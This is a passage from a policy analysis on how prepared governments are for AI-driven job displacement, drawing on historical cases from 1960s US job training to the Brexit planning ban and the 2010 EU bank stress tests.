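| Public jobs for people who cannot find work | A temporary programme in 1971 and a larger one from 1973, which Congress largely ended in 1982 |
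| An income floor for families | President Nixon's version passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate. A federal floor for elderly, blind and disabled people began in 1974 |
| Higher and longer unemployment benefits, under federal standards | A 1970 law added up to 13 weeks when unemployment is high. States still set benefit levels |
| A fully federal employment service | States still run it |

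The extra weeks of benefit are the clearest success, because they came with a trigger. Ginzberg's committee discussed public jobs in 1965 but dropped the idea because the war was straining the budget and the job market was booming. Nixon vetoed a bill that included them because they reminded him of the leaf-raking jobs of the 1930s, but he changed his mind when unemployment rose and soldiers came home from Vietnam. CLASP's *Workforce Timeline* puts the 1971 programme at $2.25 billion for 150,000 jobs, while Ginzberg recalls 200,000. Either figure is less than half of what the commission had proposed as a first step, and the programme came five years after that proposal, in response to an ordinary downturn.

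The training act had moved away from automation. Its staff began with experienced workers, assuming that machines had displaced them. Within a year, Ginzberg writes, Labor Department researchers noticed how little schooling and skill many applicants had. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-214* (1963) added special programmes for young people. As unemployment fell among white men, the act's focus shifted towards minorities, young people and the poor, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983). Some politicians had wanted this from the start. Johnson, then vice president, told Ginzberg's committee that he had won over conservative southern senators by arguing that the act would help poor black southerners support themselves. He said he had also promised them that the administration would not publicise this goal.

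This was a sensible response to the evidence, because most of the people in greatest need of help were not skilled workers displaced by machines. But it also meant the government was no longer preparing for the problem named in the law. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Eras of the New Frontier and the Great Society 1961-1969* records that in 1966 the department replaced its Office of Manpower, Automation, and Training with an office for policy, evaluation and research. The act's repeal took effect for fiscal years after June 1974, according to the U.S. Code (1994).

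Its successor, the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973, was much bigger, and public jobs became its largest part. Mullin (2022), in *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training*, reports that federal spending on employment and training peaked at over 0.4 percent of GDP in the mid-to-late 1970s and has been around 0.1 percent in recent years. The peak came after the automation scare had passed, in a decade of recession. Alarm about automation first led the government to consider training, but most of the funding came in response to high unemployment.

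### Microchips in Britain

In March 1978, the BBC broadcast *Now the Chips Are Down*, a documentary about what microprocessors might do to British jobs. The trade unionists Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman went further in *The Collapse of Work* (1979), forecasting the loss of millions of jobs. Ministers took the subject seriously. The Central Policy Review Staff, a think tank inside the Cabinet Office, wrote a paper on the social and employment effects of microelectronics in 1978, and a Department of Employment study group published *The Manpower Implications of Micro-electronic Technology* in 1979.

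The study group expected some trades to lose jobs but did not expect chips to cause mass unemployment. It thought Britain would lose more work if its firms adopted the technology later than foreign rivals. That may well be true for the country as a whole, but it does not help a typist or a watchmaker, who loses the job either way.

The government applied the same reasoning to its spending, committing £55 million to a scheme that encouraged firms to use microprocessors and £50 million to Inmos, a new state-backed chipmaker. These plans were for adoption and offered almost nothing to workers displaced by chips.

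The number of people out of work and claiming benefits still rose from about 1.3 million in 1979 to more than 3 million in early 1982, mainly because of high interest rates, a strong pound and a world recession. In factory surveys by the Policy Studies Institute, managers attributed only a small share of manufacturing's job losses to microelectronics, which supported the officials' view of the technology.

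Being right about chips did not help much, because the country still had to support twice as many unemployed people. The benefit system did pay them, and that is an important part of readiness. The Youth Opportunities Programme, which ministers had started in 1978 for ordinary youth unemployment, took in more than half a million people in 1981–82. But its larger replacement, the Youth Training Scheme, did not begin until 1983, and in 1982 the government abolished the supplement that tied unemployment benefit to past earnings. The number of claimants stayed near 3 million until 1987.

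This case is the closest of the four to a test of how a rich state copes when unemployment more than doubles in three years. The useful measures were those that helped people regardless of why they had lost their jobs. A government that prepared such measures would not need to settle first whether AI complements workers or replaces them.

### A warning and a dismissal, three months apart

In December 2016, a month before President Obama left office, the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which Furman's Council of Economic Advisers helped produce. The report cited estimates that automation threatened 9 to 47 percent of American jobs over the next decade or two. It recommended more training, wage insurance and stronger unemployment insurance. It calculated that a sixfold increase in training funds would allow 2.5 million more people to retrain each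 year.

The United States had about 150 million jobs, so the low estimate implies losing around a million a year, and the high estimate somewhere between 3.5 and 7 million. The extra places could have covered only the low estimate, and they had only been proposed. Obama had asked Congress for wage insurance early in 2016 without success, and his administration had a month left to act on the rest.

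In March 2017, Steven Mnuchin, President Trump's treasury secretary, told the news site Axios that AI would not take American jobs for another 50 to 100 years, and that the issue was not on his radar. He later explained that he had been thinking of something like the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2, and agreed that workers needed to prepare for new technology.

Mnuchin's calm looked justified for a while, as unemployment fell from 4.7 percent in December 2016 to 3.5 percent at the end of 2019. His forecast of 50 to 100 years implied that officials could safely ignore the subject for their whole careers. Yet by July 2025, less than a decade later, Trump's second administration was telling the Labor Department to plan for scenarios with different levels of AI impact.

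It is harder to show that the dismissal made the country less ready. Officials who played down AI could still promote training, and in 2018 Trump created a National Council for the American Worker and asked companies to pledge training places. Neither administration secured the stronger unemployment insurance that the 2016 report recommended, and what a displaced worker could claim changed little despite the large change of tone in 2017.

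### Trade with China

Imports are a different cause of job loss from automation, but economists have measured their effects much more closely. In March 2000, President Clinton argued that permanent normal trade relations with China would let American companies export products without exporting jobs. Supporters of trade generally expected that workers who lost their jobs would move into other work, with some government help.

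*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimated that competition from China cost the United States between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011. Feenstra, Ma and Xu later found that growing exports had offset much of the loss. Even the higher figure is less than 2 percent of American jobs, and national unemployment was below 5 percent in 2006 and 2007. A labour ministry that watched only the national unemployment rate could have concluded that workers were adjusting well.

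Job losses from Chinese imports were concentrated in places that made goods such as furniture, clothing and toys. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, although the growth in Chinese imports had levelled off around 2010. Few people moved away, and new employers did not replace most of the lost factory work.

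The government already had a programme to retrain and support workers who lost their jobs to imports. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, as part of a law that let President Kennedy negotiate lower tariffs. Its rules were so strict that no workers qualified until 1969. Congress later loosened them, but groups of workers still had to petition the Labor Department and show that trade had contributed to their layoffs. Most service workers could not qualify until 2009, by which time much of the damage had been done.

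*The China Syndrome* (2013), by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, found that government payments in an area rose by about $58 per resident for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for only 23 cents of that, while disability insurance accounted for about $8. Disability insurance was not designed for redundant factory workers, and few people who go onto it return to work.

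Trade Adjustment Assistance had legal authority, a budget and trained staff for decades before the China trade shock, which is more than any government now has for AI. It still missed most of the people affected, largely because workers qualified only if trade was shown to have caused their job losses. Showing that AI caused a job loss would be even harder.

The 2015 law that renewed this programme also set an end date for it. Eligibility narrowed in July 2021, and on 1 July 2022 the Labor Department lost its authority to certify new groups of workers, though those already certified could keep their benefits. Three years later, Congress had not revived the programme.

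## How the claim enters official forecasts and scenarios

Budget officials base their employment forecasts on economic models rather than ministers' speeches, and other departments plan around the results. If claims that AI complements workers make governments less ready for rapid automation, we might expect to find the assumption that AI will augment workers somewhere in those forecasts.

American and British budget forecasts assume that unemployment returns to a normal rate within a few years. This resembles the claim that AI complements workers, but economists adopted the assumption long before ministers said anything about AI. Britain also has official scenarios in which AI puts very large numbers of people out of work, but it is hard to find an employment programme that has changed because of them.

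### Unemployment in the planning baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, publishes a ten-year baseline projection of the federal budget under current law. For the first few years, its economists forecast unemployment from current conditions. After that, they set it close to the "noncyclical" rate, the level they expect when the economy is neither booming nor in recession. In the February 2026 outlook, unemployment stayed between 4 and 5 percent for the whole decade, and AI appeared mainly as a modest boost to productivity.

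In November 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK government's official forecasts, expected unemployment to reach about 5 percent in 2026 and then fall to 4.1 percent, its estimate of the long-run equilibrium. It expected AI to help productivity a little, but cut its forecast for productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent a year.

In both forecasts, unemployment returns to normal largely because forecasters assume it will. They have good reasons for this assumption. When unemployment rises, central banks usually cut interest rates, some firms hire from the larger pool of applicants, and some workers retrain or move. Unemployment has come back down after every modern recession, although it took years after 2008.

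The normal unemployment rate depends on how quickly people lose jobs and find new ones. If a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at *s* / (*s* + *f*). For example, if 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 23 percent of the unemployed find work, unemployment settles at 4.2 percent. If AI raised the first share to 1.5 percent and lowered the second to 15 percent, unemployment would settle at 9.1 percent.

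A budget office that expected rapid automation could include its effect on unemployment in the baseline forecast. If the office keeps the old unemployment rate, it is in effect forecasting that AI will not much change the balance between workers losing jobs and finding them. This is a weaker claim than complementarity, since AI could replace many workers who quickly find other jobs. But the two claims imply nearly the same spending on unemployment benefits.

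Including mass displacement in the baseline forecast might not make a government better prepared. British chancellors must show they are on course to meet their fiscal rules under the OBR's forecast. If the OBR forecast 9 percent unemployment, the chancellor would have to cut spending or raise taxes, and new money for preparation could be among the first things cut.

Relying on a single forecast also affects how bills to prepare for job losses are scored. Congress might, for example, consider one bill that pays for 5,000 extra benefit staff now and another that extends benefits only if unemployment passes 9 percent. If the baseline never goes above 5 percent, the first bill shows its full cost and no gain. The second looks almost free, unless the scorers allow for a small chance of unemployment reaching 9 percent. This makes it easier to pass emergency powers than to fund the staff needed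 to use them.

In a December 2024 report, CBO discussed how AI could change employment, wages and the division of income between workers and owners of capital, and how these changes could affect the budget. CBO did not estimate the cost of rapid automation in the report.

### How displacement would affect tax revenue

Governments often tax wages more heavily than profits, so revenue depends on who receives a country's income as well as on how much income there is. In simplified form:

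revenue = (labour tax rate × labour income) + (capital tax rate × taxable capital income)

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any particular country. The tax rate is 30 percent on labour income and 15 percent on capital income.

| Case | Labour income | Taxable capital income | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before displacement | 60 | 40 | 18 + 6 = 24 |
| 10 moves from labour to capital | 50 | 50 | 15 + 7.5 = 22.5 |
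| The same 10 goes abroad untaxed | 50 | 40 | 15 + 6 = 21 |

In the second case the country earns as much as before, but the government collects 6 percent less. If the profits go to a foreign AI company that pays no tax in the country, the loss rises to 12.5 percent.

Economic growth could make up the difference. With the new division of income, the tax base would have to grow by about 7 percent to bring revenue back to 24 in the second case, and by about 14 percent in the third. A large AI boom might produce that much growth. Parliament could also make up the difference by raising the capital tax rate to 18 percent if the profits stayed in the country, or to 22.5 percent if they left, but companies might respond by moving more of their profits abroad.

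Spending would rise at the same time. If the government replaced 30 percent of the 10 in lost wages, it would pay out 3. In the case where profits go abroad, this would leave 18 for everything else, a quarter less than at the start.

The example leaves out sales taxes and the second tax that many governments charge on profits when shareholders receive them. It also leaves out pay rises for workers whom AI augments, which would increase revenue. But it shows why a fund for displaced workers is fragile if it depends on wage taxes, because revenue from those taxes would fall just as claims increased.

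### Britain's five AI scenarios

One of the five futures described in *AI Scenarios 2030* is much like the third case. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), led by the UK's chief scientific adviser, published the scenarios on 15 June 2026.

This was the second set of scenarios. Officials wrote the first set in a hurry in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. The full report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), has January 2024 on its cover, but GO-Science gives April 2025 as the publication date. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) dates publication to 2023, the year officials did the work.

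One of the original scenarios was called "AI Disrupts the Workforce". In it, technology firms control highly capable but specialised AI systems, automation begins to disrupt employment, and businesses profit while the public turns against AI. British officials had described disruptive automation as a possible future about a year before Clifford's action plan, even though British policy was optimistic in tone.

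The first report was less useful on how to respond. GO-Science identified three "low regret" areas, where action would help in any of the futures: reducing bias in AI, spreading AI skills, and international collaboration. It did not include income for people who lose their jobs.

To build the first set, officials chose five factors that were important and highly uncertain, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. This gave 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the work.

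For the 2026 set, GO-Science kept most of this framework but rewrote the evidence and all the scenarios. It now uses six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who can get access to the best models, whether people can control AI and limit its misuse, how widely people and firms adopt it, how far it displaces labour, and how well countries cooperate. Labour displacement used to be part of the adoption uncertainty. Separating the two was an improvement, because a firm can use a lot of AI without cutting staff.

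Officials score each uncertainty from 1 to 5. On the displacement scale, a score of 1 matches the claim that AI complements workers. In that case AI mainly augments workers and creates many new roles, though it still replaces some existing ones. A score of 5 means AI mainly substitutes for workers, replacing large numbers of them and creating fewer new roles.

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | What happens to workers |
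|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses mostly affect junior and routine roles, or firms only hire less |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | The most exposed sectors make large layoffs, but most people find other work, often for less pay |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Some roles disappear, many new ones emerge, and unemployment stays stable |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and half of those replaced find new work |
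| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment goes above recession levels while the economy grows quickly |

AI is less capable in the Open Frontier scenario than in the Augmented Growth scenario, but it displaces more workers in Open Frontier. Cheap, freely available models let many firms automate routine work there, without the boom that creates new jobs in Augmented Growth.

Augmented Growth is also the only one of the five scenarios with entirely new themes. In 2023, officials left out largely benign scenarios because they wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. GO-Science added this one to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The British scenarios thus present augmentation as one possible future among five, which is sensible.

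The displacement score is harder to use for planning, because it combines the number of people who lose work with the number of new roles and does not measure speed. PoliticsHome describes modelling by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, in which AI gradually displaces nearly 1.5 million British workers. Spread evenly over 15 years, that would be about 100,000 people a year, but the government would need a very different response if it happened over two years, at about 750,000 a year.

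GO-Science does not give unemployment rates either. Its phrase "recession-era levels" could mean the 8.5 percent that Britain reached in 2011 or the nearly 12 percent of 1984. In a labour force of about 35 million, the difference is more than a million people. A department would have to choose its own figure before working out how many staff it needed.

### Two outcomes from equally capable AI

The comparison between the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios is the most useful part of the report for judging claims that AI complements workers. AI has the same capability score in both scenarios, matching an average person at most cognitive tasks. It can also automate most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or more.

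In Augmented Growth, law, custom and practical difficulties keep people involved in most of this work. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff drastically, and a shortage of computing power limits how much they can automate. Workers whom AI makes more productive earn more and spend the extra money in restaurants and on building work, which creates jobs in both industries. Real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s.

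In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs people can do remotely, starting in 2029. An AI replacement costs far less than a worker, and competition from new AI-based companies pushes established firms to accept the legal risks. Entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Unemployed people and those on lower pay spend less, which almost cancels out the growth AI would have brought. Much of the profit goes overseas, tax revenue from wages falls, and welfare spending rises.

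On this account, whether AI complements workers depends heavily on costs, laws and the choices of firms. A minister who predicts that AI will complement workers is therefore forecasting all of these as well as the technology. The forecast could be right, but it needs more support than the observation that today's AI mostly helps people with their tasks.

Some of these conditions could also easily change. In the Augmented Growth scenario, a shortage of computing power helps to preserve jobs, but the British government is trying to end that shortage by building data centres. In the Transformation Economy scenario, Britain relies on computing power from elsewhere in Europe, which sends even more of the profit abroad. More data centres might therefore keep taxable income in Britain while making it cheaper to automate British jobs.

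The two futures might look much alike until 2029, when the large, sudden workforce changes in Transformation Economy begin. In both, AI improves quickly during the late 2020s. A government that waited for employment figures to show which future it was in could have less than a year to respond.

GO-Science warns that the conditions keeping people involved in its Augmented Growth scenario may not last through the 2030s, which could lead to large structural unemployment. It also warns that slow progress in its Slow Burn scenario could either give institutions more time to prepare or leave them unready for a sudden breakthrough. In that scenario, officials who claimed that AI complements workers would be right for years, which might make the later shock harder to foresee.

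Governor Barr of the Federal Reserve drew a similar contrast in 2025. A central bank has limited tools for the more disruptive future. It could cut interest rates to revive spending, which would help waiters and builders in a scenario like Transformation Economy. But lower rates would do little for an accountant if AI did the same work for a fraction of the price.

### What the scenarios leave out

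GO-Science did not estimate how likely each scenario is, and it marked the report as not a statement of policy. It also left out any UK government response, so that departments could test different policies against the same scenarios. The scenarios are therefore not forecasts of what will happen in Britain, where ministers would surely respond if unemployment reached recession levels.

Leaving out probabilities is defensible. In January 2026, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* concluded that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions. Made-up probabilities would have looked more precise than that evidence allows. A stress test doesn't need them either, just as engineers can work out whether a bridge would survive a flood without knowing when a flood will come.

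But a budget office needs a rough idea of how likely each scenario is to decide how much to spend. An official who thinks Transformation Economy has a 1 percent chance will prepare less for it than one who thinks it has a 30 percent chance, and the report gives neither a reason to change their mind. An official who already expects augmentation can read all five scenarios, treat Augmented Growth as the realistic one, and keep planning as before.

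The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, hopes that departments will use the scenarios as a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI. The scenarios give departments several futures to test their plans against, whereas the OBR's baseline gives the Treasury one set of central numbers to budget with. The report does not require departments to change plans that fail in one of the futures, or require the Treasury to pay for the changes.

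### Whether any plans have changed

GO-Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios and that they are in regular demand. Its detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which tested its strategies against the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. Officials there assumed that AI would be highly capable, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about what each scenario would mean for health and care.

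The exercise was serious but not mainly about job losses. The health department adapted the uncertainties about access, security, adoption and global cooperation to its own field. Labour displacement was not among them, although officials also examined the effect on the health workforce. The published account describes the method and does not mention any budget or programme that changed as a result.

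The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system and job centres, has the most at stake, but it is not among the 13 departments and agencies that GO-Science lists as contributors to its workshops. Those listed include the Treasury, the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Transport. Work and Pensions may have used the scenarios since then, but it does not seem to have helped shape the part that concerns it most.

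The process also lost one of its sponsors, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had helped to produce the scenarios and housed the unit on AI and the future of work. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that peers were asking about the department's abolition by 22 July. Reorganisations often slow this kind of work, whatever ministers believe about jobs.

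#### The Milburn report

The review of youth unemployment by Alan Milburn, a former Labour cabinet minister, is a good test of whether the scenarios reached employment policy. The Department for Work and Pensions published it as *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (2026) on 17 November, five months after the scenarios. Nearly one million young people in Britain are not in education, employment or training. Milburn proposes a ten-year programme to guarantee every young person the opportunity to earn or learn.

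The programme would run well past 2030, when all five AI scenarios are set. In *What's Plan B?* (2026), the policy writer Sam Freedman says that Milburn's review assumes a labour market with plenty of jobs. He says Milburn acknowledges that AI could have a big impact but has no alternative plan if it does.

The charge would be unfair as a description of how Milburn sees today's labour market. His interim report in May described a long decline in entry-level work. According to FE News, he found that the economy had 1.6 million fewer low- and medium-skilled jobs and that vacancies in hospitality had halved in four years. In the foreword to the final report, he writes that too many young people lack opportunity, not effort.

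The charge is stronger as a criticism of Milburn's remedy, which looks "above all" to employers to give young people opportunities. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, many employers have stopped recruiting beginners, so a programme that depends on them to offer first jobs would clearly struggle. Freedman's own guess is that youth unemployment could reach 30 to 40 percent in such a future, though GO-Science does not give a figure.

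A promise to let people earn or learn includes a partial fallback, because people who cannot find work could study. Clegg and Cominetti (2026), in *Can Milburn rise to the scale of Britain’s NEETs challenge?*, cite figures showing that 15.6 percent of young people in the UK are outside education, employment and training, compared with 10.6 percent in Germany and 6.1 percent in the Netherlands. They attribute the UK's poor position more to a lack of education than to low employment. If they are right, expanding education would be worthwhile with or without AI.

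But young people eventually finish their courses, and the University of Bath's *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis* argues that technical education cannot create demand for labour. The UK had 707,000 vacancies between May and July 2026, the lowest in more than five years. There were more young people than that outside work and education, and they would have to compete with everyone else for those jobs. The comparison is rough, because vacancies turn over quickly and many of these young people are ill or not looking for work. It still suggests that the programme would start with few spare vacancies if hiring fell further.

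As part of GO-Science's method, policymakers consider what would happen if a policy they expected to work failed. Officials could apply this to the Milburn programme by assuming that employers offer half as many first jobs as planned, even if they don't think that is likely. They would then need to decide whether the state would create jobs itself, pay for longer courses or support more people on benefits, and estimate the cost of each option.

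#### Kendall and Burnham

On 30 November 2026, two senior Labour politicians described how little attention the government had paid to AI. In *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), the former technology secretary writes that AI has not been a top priority for the government so far. She calls its effect on jobs arguably more immediate and pressing than the existential risks that have dominated recent debate.

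After leaving office, Kendall wrote that some jobs will decline and others will "disappear altogether", which is blunter than her department's January progress report. This is consistent with ministers using softer language in office than they would choose for themselves, though knowledge about AI had also advanced in the ten months since the report, and her view may have changed with it.

She also wants much more public support for British AI companies. She points out that US venture capital investment in AI last year was $194 billion, more than six times the total for the EU and the UK. If British companies earned more of the profits from automation, Britain could tax more of that income, as in the second case of the revenue example. Displaced workers would benefit only if the government spent some of the revenue on them.

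Burnham spoke the same day to the Liaison Committee, which consists of House of Commons committee chairs. Freedman quotes him as saying, "I had to be persuaded to appoint an AI Minister in the Cabinet." Burnham added that he was extremely relieved he had done so, and that the importance people attached to AI had changed unbelievably in his four months in office.

Burnham said he had not been convinced that AI needed its own minister in the cabinet. He did not say that he saw no need to prepare because he expected AI to augment workers, so his account is not direct evidence that complementarity claims cause unreadiness. Reassuring official language may have contributed to his view, but new prime ministers also have many other problems, and inattention would explain his account just as well.

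His evidence also shows how a government can take a severe scenario seriously for one purpose and not for another. The AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, had written to him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. In the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister says that AI improving itself without human involvement appears to have come much closer in recent months.

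In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, this kind of automated AI research leads to systems that outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also pushes unemployment above recession levels. Burnham responded to the safety risk by proposing four international guardrails and setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), mentions jobs only once, as something AI can help create.

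There may be good reasons to deal with safety first, since losing control of AI could be far worse than a recession. But rapid progress in AI could cause mass layoffs before the government has finished its work on safety. The same announcement refers to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible. A successful attack on the benefits system during a wave of layoffs would combine the two problems.

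By early December, the government seemed to be catching up. Freedman cites a report that it was scrambling at the last minute to add AI policies to its forthcoming ten-year plan. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*. The new AI Economics Institute may give departments better numbers than those in the scenarios.

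The scramble is some evidence that the scenarios had little influence on the plan before then, although they had been public for nearly six months. The reason is less clear. The previous government commissioned them, one of the departments behind them was broken up, and the new prime minister had other priorities. These facts could explain the lack of influence even if nobody believed that AI would complement workers.

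Kendall proposes to give every department a named AI minister, who would have to set out what AI means for that department and produce a strategy linked to the next Spending Review, when the Treasury sets departments' budgets. That would connect scenarios to budgets, which GO-Science cannot do alone. For Work and Pensions, a useful strategy would include a costed plan for supporting the 500,000 people left without work if AI replaced one million within a year and, as in Transformation Economy, only half of them found new work.

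## When governments did not plan for outcomes they had ruled out

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether British departments made little use of the AI scenarios because they expected augmentation or because they were busy with other things. Three older cases are better documented. The British government refused to plan for a vote to leave the European Union (EU) in 2016. European supervisors left a government default out of their bank stress tests in 2010. Britain prepared for influenza before Covid-19 arrived.

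A public commitment causes unreadiness only if it becomes an order or assumption that officials follow, and they therefore don't write a plan they would otherwise have written. The missing plan must also make the outcome worse. The referendum is the only case with clear evidence of an order not to plan, and even there the harm is hard to measure.

### The ban on planning for a Leave vote

David Cameron, the prime minister, called the referendum and campaigned to stay in the EU. He promised to carry out the decision and remain in office whatever the result. The government therefore knew it might have to act on either outcome.

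Cameron nevertheless banned officials across government from making contingency plans for a Leave vote or having any contact with Leave campaigners, according to Global Government Forum's *UK cabinet secretaries defend pre-vote Brexit planning* (2016). The only exception was planning by the Treasury and the Bank of England for trouble in financial markets.

Two weeks after the vote, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, told MPs that the ban on planning was "not an oversight", according to the hearing transcript, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016* (2016). Ministers had discussed the question before the campaign. Hammond argued that if departments had studied the consequences of leaving and their work had leaked, people would have seen it as interference in the campaign. He also said that there was no rush because leaving would take years, and that nobody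 could plan properly until other countries had shown their positions.

The committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, who had supported Leave, pointed out that officials prepare for a change of government before every general election and that this work never leaks. The Foreign Office's top official replied that an election can bring in a new government, whereas the existing government was due to stay until 2020. The reply explains why officials prepare before elections, but it doesn't show that a Leave plan would have leaked.

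Oliver Letwin, the minister who ran the unit that began work on Brexit after the vote, gave a different reason in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016). He said only a new prime minister could decide how to negotiate. But ministers could not have used this argument before the vote, when they were telling the public that Cameron would stay. Letwin's unit was recruiting a team, collecting facts about tariffs and writing papers on the options without knowing who the next prime minister would be, so officials could have started the same work six months earlier.

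The government's five-year national security strategy of 2015 is the clearest example of a goal being treated as a forecast. It covered the period of the referendum but did not mention a possible exit. When Blunt asked why, Letwin answered that the government's "firm intent was to remain part of the EU". But the government had left that decision to voters, so its intention was a poor guide to the outcome. A joint parliamentary committee later called the omission a "failing", Civil Service World reported.

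### What the ban cost, and how officials worked around it

The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Equipping the Government for Brexit* (2016) described the UK government's decision not to prepare for Brexit as "gross negligence". *UK Government 'negligent' for not preparing for Brexit, MPs say* (May, 2016) reports that the MPs also thought the decision had worsened the uncertainty after the vote.

A former head of the Foreign Office told MPs that only about 20 British civil servants had hands-on experience of trade negotiations, Global Government Forum reported. This shortage was decades old, because the EU had negotiated Britain's trade deals. Planning earlier would have revealed the shortage sooner but might not have fixed it.

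Jeremy Heywood, then head of the civil service, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that he could not usefully have done much more. Leave campaigners disagreed about what they wanted, so officials had no single proposal to plan for. Within three months of the vote, the government had created two departments and filled most of about 60 senior jobs in them. Britain did not formally begin the exit process until March 2017.

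*Ten years on from the vote to leave the EU* (Brecknell, 2026) reports that at least 22,000 officials were working on Brexit when preparations for leaving without a deal were at their height. Most of that work came from Brexit itself and from political disagreement about its form. The government probably lost a few months of preparation and a good deal of credibility because of the ban on planning, but nobody has shown that the ban changed the terms on which Britain left.

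Preparation by the financial authorities helped keep markets working, although the pound fell sharply. On the morning after the vote, the governor of the Bank of England said that the Bank was ready to lend more than £250 billion through its normal facilities, and that it had tested the largest banks against worse conditions than the country then faced (*Statement from the Governor of the Bank of England*, Carney, 2016).

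The Bank was better placed to prepare than government departments were. It has its own legal responsibility for financial stability, and a Leave vote could have caused a panic within hours. Months earlier, it had also said publicly that the referendum was the biggest near-term domestic risk to the financial system. Some Leave campaigners accused it of bias, so preparing openly did it some political harm, but the Bank could withstand that.

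Other officials did some preparation despite the ban. Parliament had passed a law requiring the government to publish papers on alternatives to EU membership, and Heywood said the research for them became extremely valuable. In the last 28 days of the campaign, he and his senior colleagues held an away day to discuss the issues they would face after a Leave vote, including whether to create a trade department. He did not think Cameron knew about it. The civil service had done "zero work" on a vote for Scottish independence before the 2014 referendum, when it was under a stricter instruction and had no such papers to write.

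The strongest evidence that the commitment did not make the ban inevitable comes from 1975. Harold Wilson's government also recommended staying in the European Community, but it told officials to plan for withdrawal, while Cameron's told them not to. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017) describes a "fairly intensive" programme of planning led by the Cabinet Office. Officials studied how long withdrawal would take, what it would cost, and what would happen to farm subsidies and tariffs.

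Governments can also change course. In 2017, the Foreign Affairs Committee warned that failing to plan for "no deal" would repeat the earlier mistake (Regulation Tomorrow, 2017). Theresa May's government later made extensive no-deal plans while trying to get a deal. The Border Force wrote a core plan for what it would need in any outcome, such as more customs staff, and additional plans for particular deals.

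Heywood thought the problem went beyond Cameron. He told MPs that politicians are "very reluctant to put their names to two different scenarios" in an even-handed way.

### Stress tests that left out a default

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a bad scenario and whether it has enough capital to absorb the loss. European supervisors published tests of 91 banks in July 2010, two months after other euro-area governments had agreed to lend Greece the money it needed to pay its debts. Official policy was that no euro-area state would default. Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), had said in April that default was not an issue for Greece.

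The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated the EU's 2010 bank stress tests. The worst scenario in its *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) combined a second recession with a fall in government bond prices. In that scenario, only seven banks fell below the required capital ratio, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. CEBS described the result as rather strong but warned against complacency.

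The result depended on which bonds the supervisors counted. Banks put bonds they may soon sell in a "trading book" and value them at market prices. They put bonds they mean to keep in a "banking book", where a lower market price need not count as a loss if the borrower is going to repay. Supervisors applied the fall in bond prices only to the trading book, although banks held most of their government debt in the banking book. CEBS acknowledged that the scenario "excluded the possibility of a sovereign default".

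A hypothetical bank has €5 billion of capital and €10 billion of Greek bonds, €2 billion of them in the trading book. The test assumed that Greek bonds would lose about 23 percent of their value but applied that loss only to the trading book, so the bank would record a loss of €0.46 billion. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, private investors gave up 53.5 percent of the face value of their bonds. A loss of that size on all €10 billion would be €5.35 billion, more than the bank's capital.

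VoxEU's *EU banks and sovereign debt exposures* explains that supervisors left out the banking book because the test covered only two years, and the new European rescue fund was large enough to lend to the weakest countries for that long. Unlike Cameron's wish to stay in the EU, the commitment to lend had money behind it, which made default less likely.

The forecast was correct for the test period, which ended in December 2011. But Greece restructured its debt in March 2012, and banks that still held Greek bonds took the losses. People can be unprepared for what happens after the period a plan covers, even if the plan's forecast was right for that whole period.

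There is no public evidence that politicians told supervisors to leave out a default, and they may not have needed to. According to CEBS, the ECB developed the bond-price scenario and proposed the size of the losses. At the time, the ECB was also publicly opposing a default and buying Greek bonds. It therefore had an interest in a mild scenario, though that doesn't prove the interest affected the numbers.

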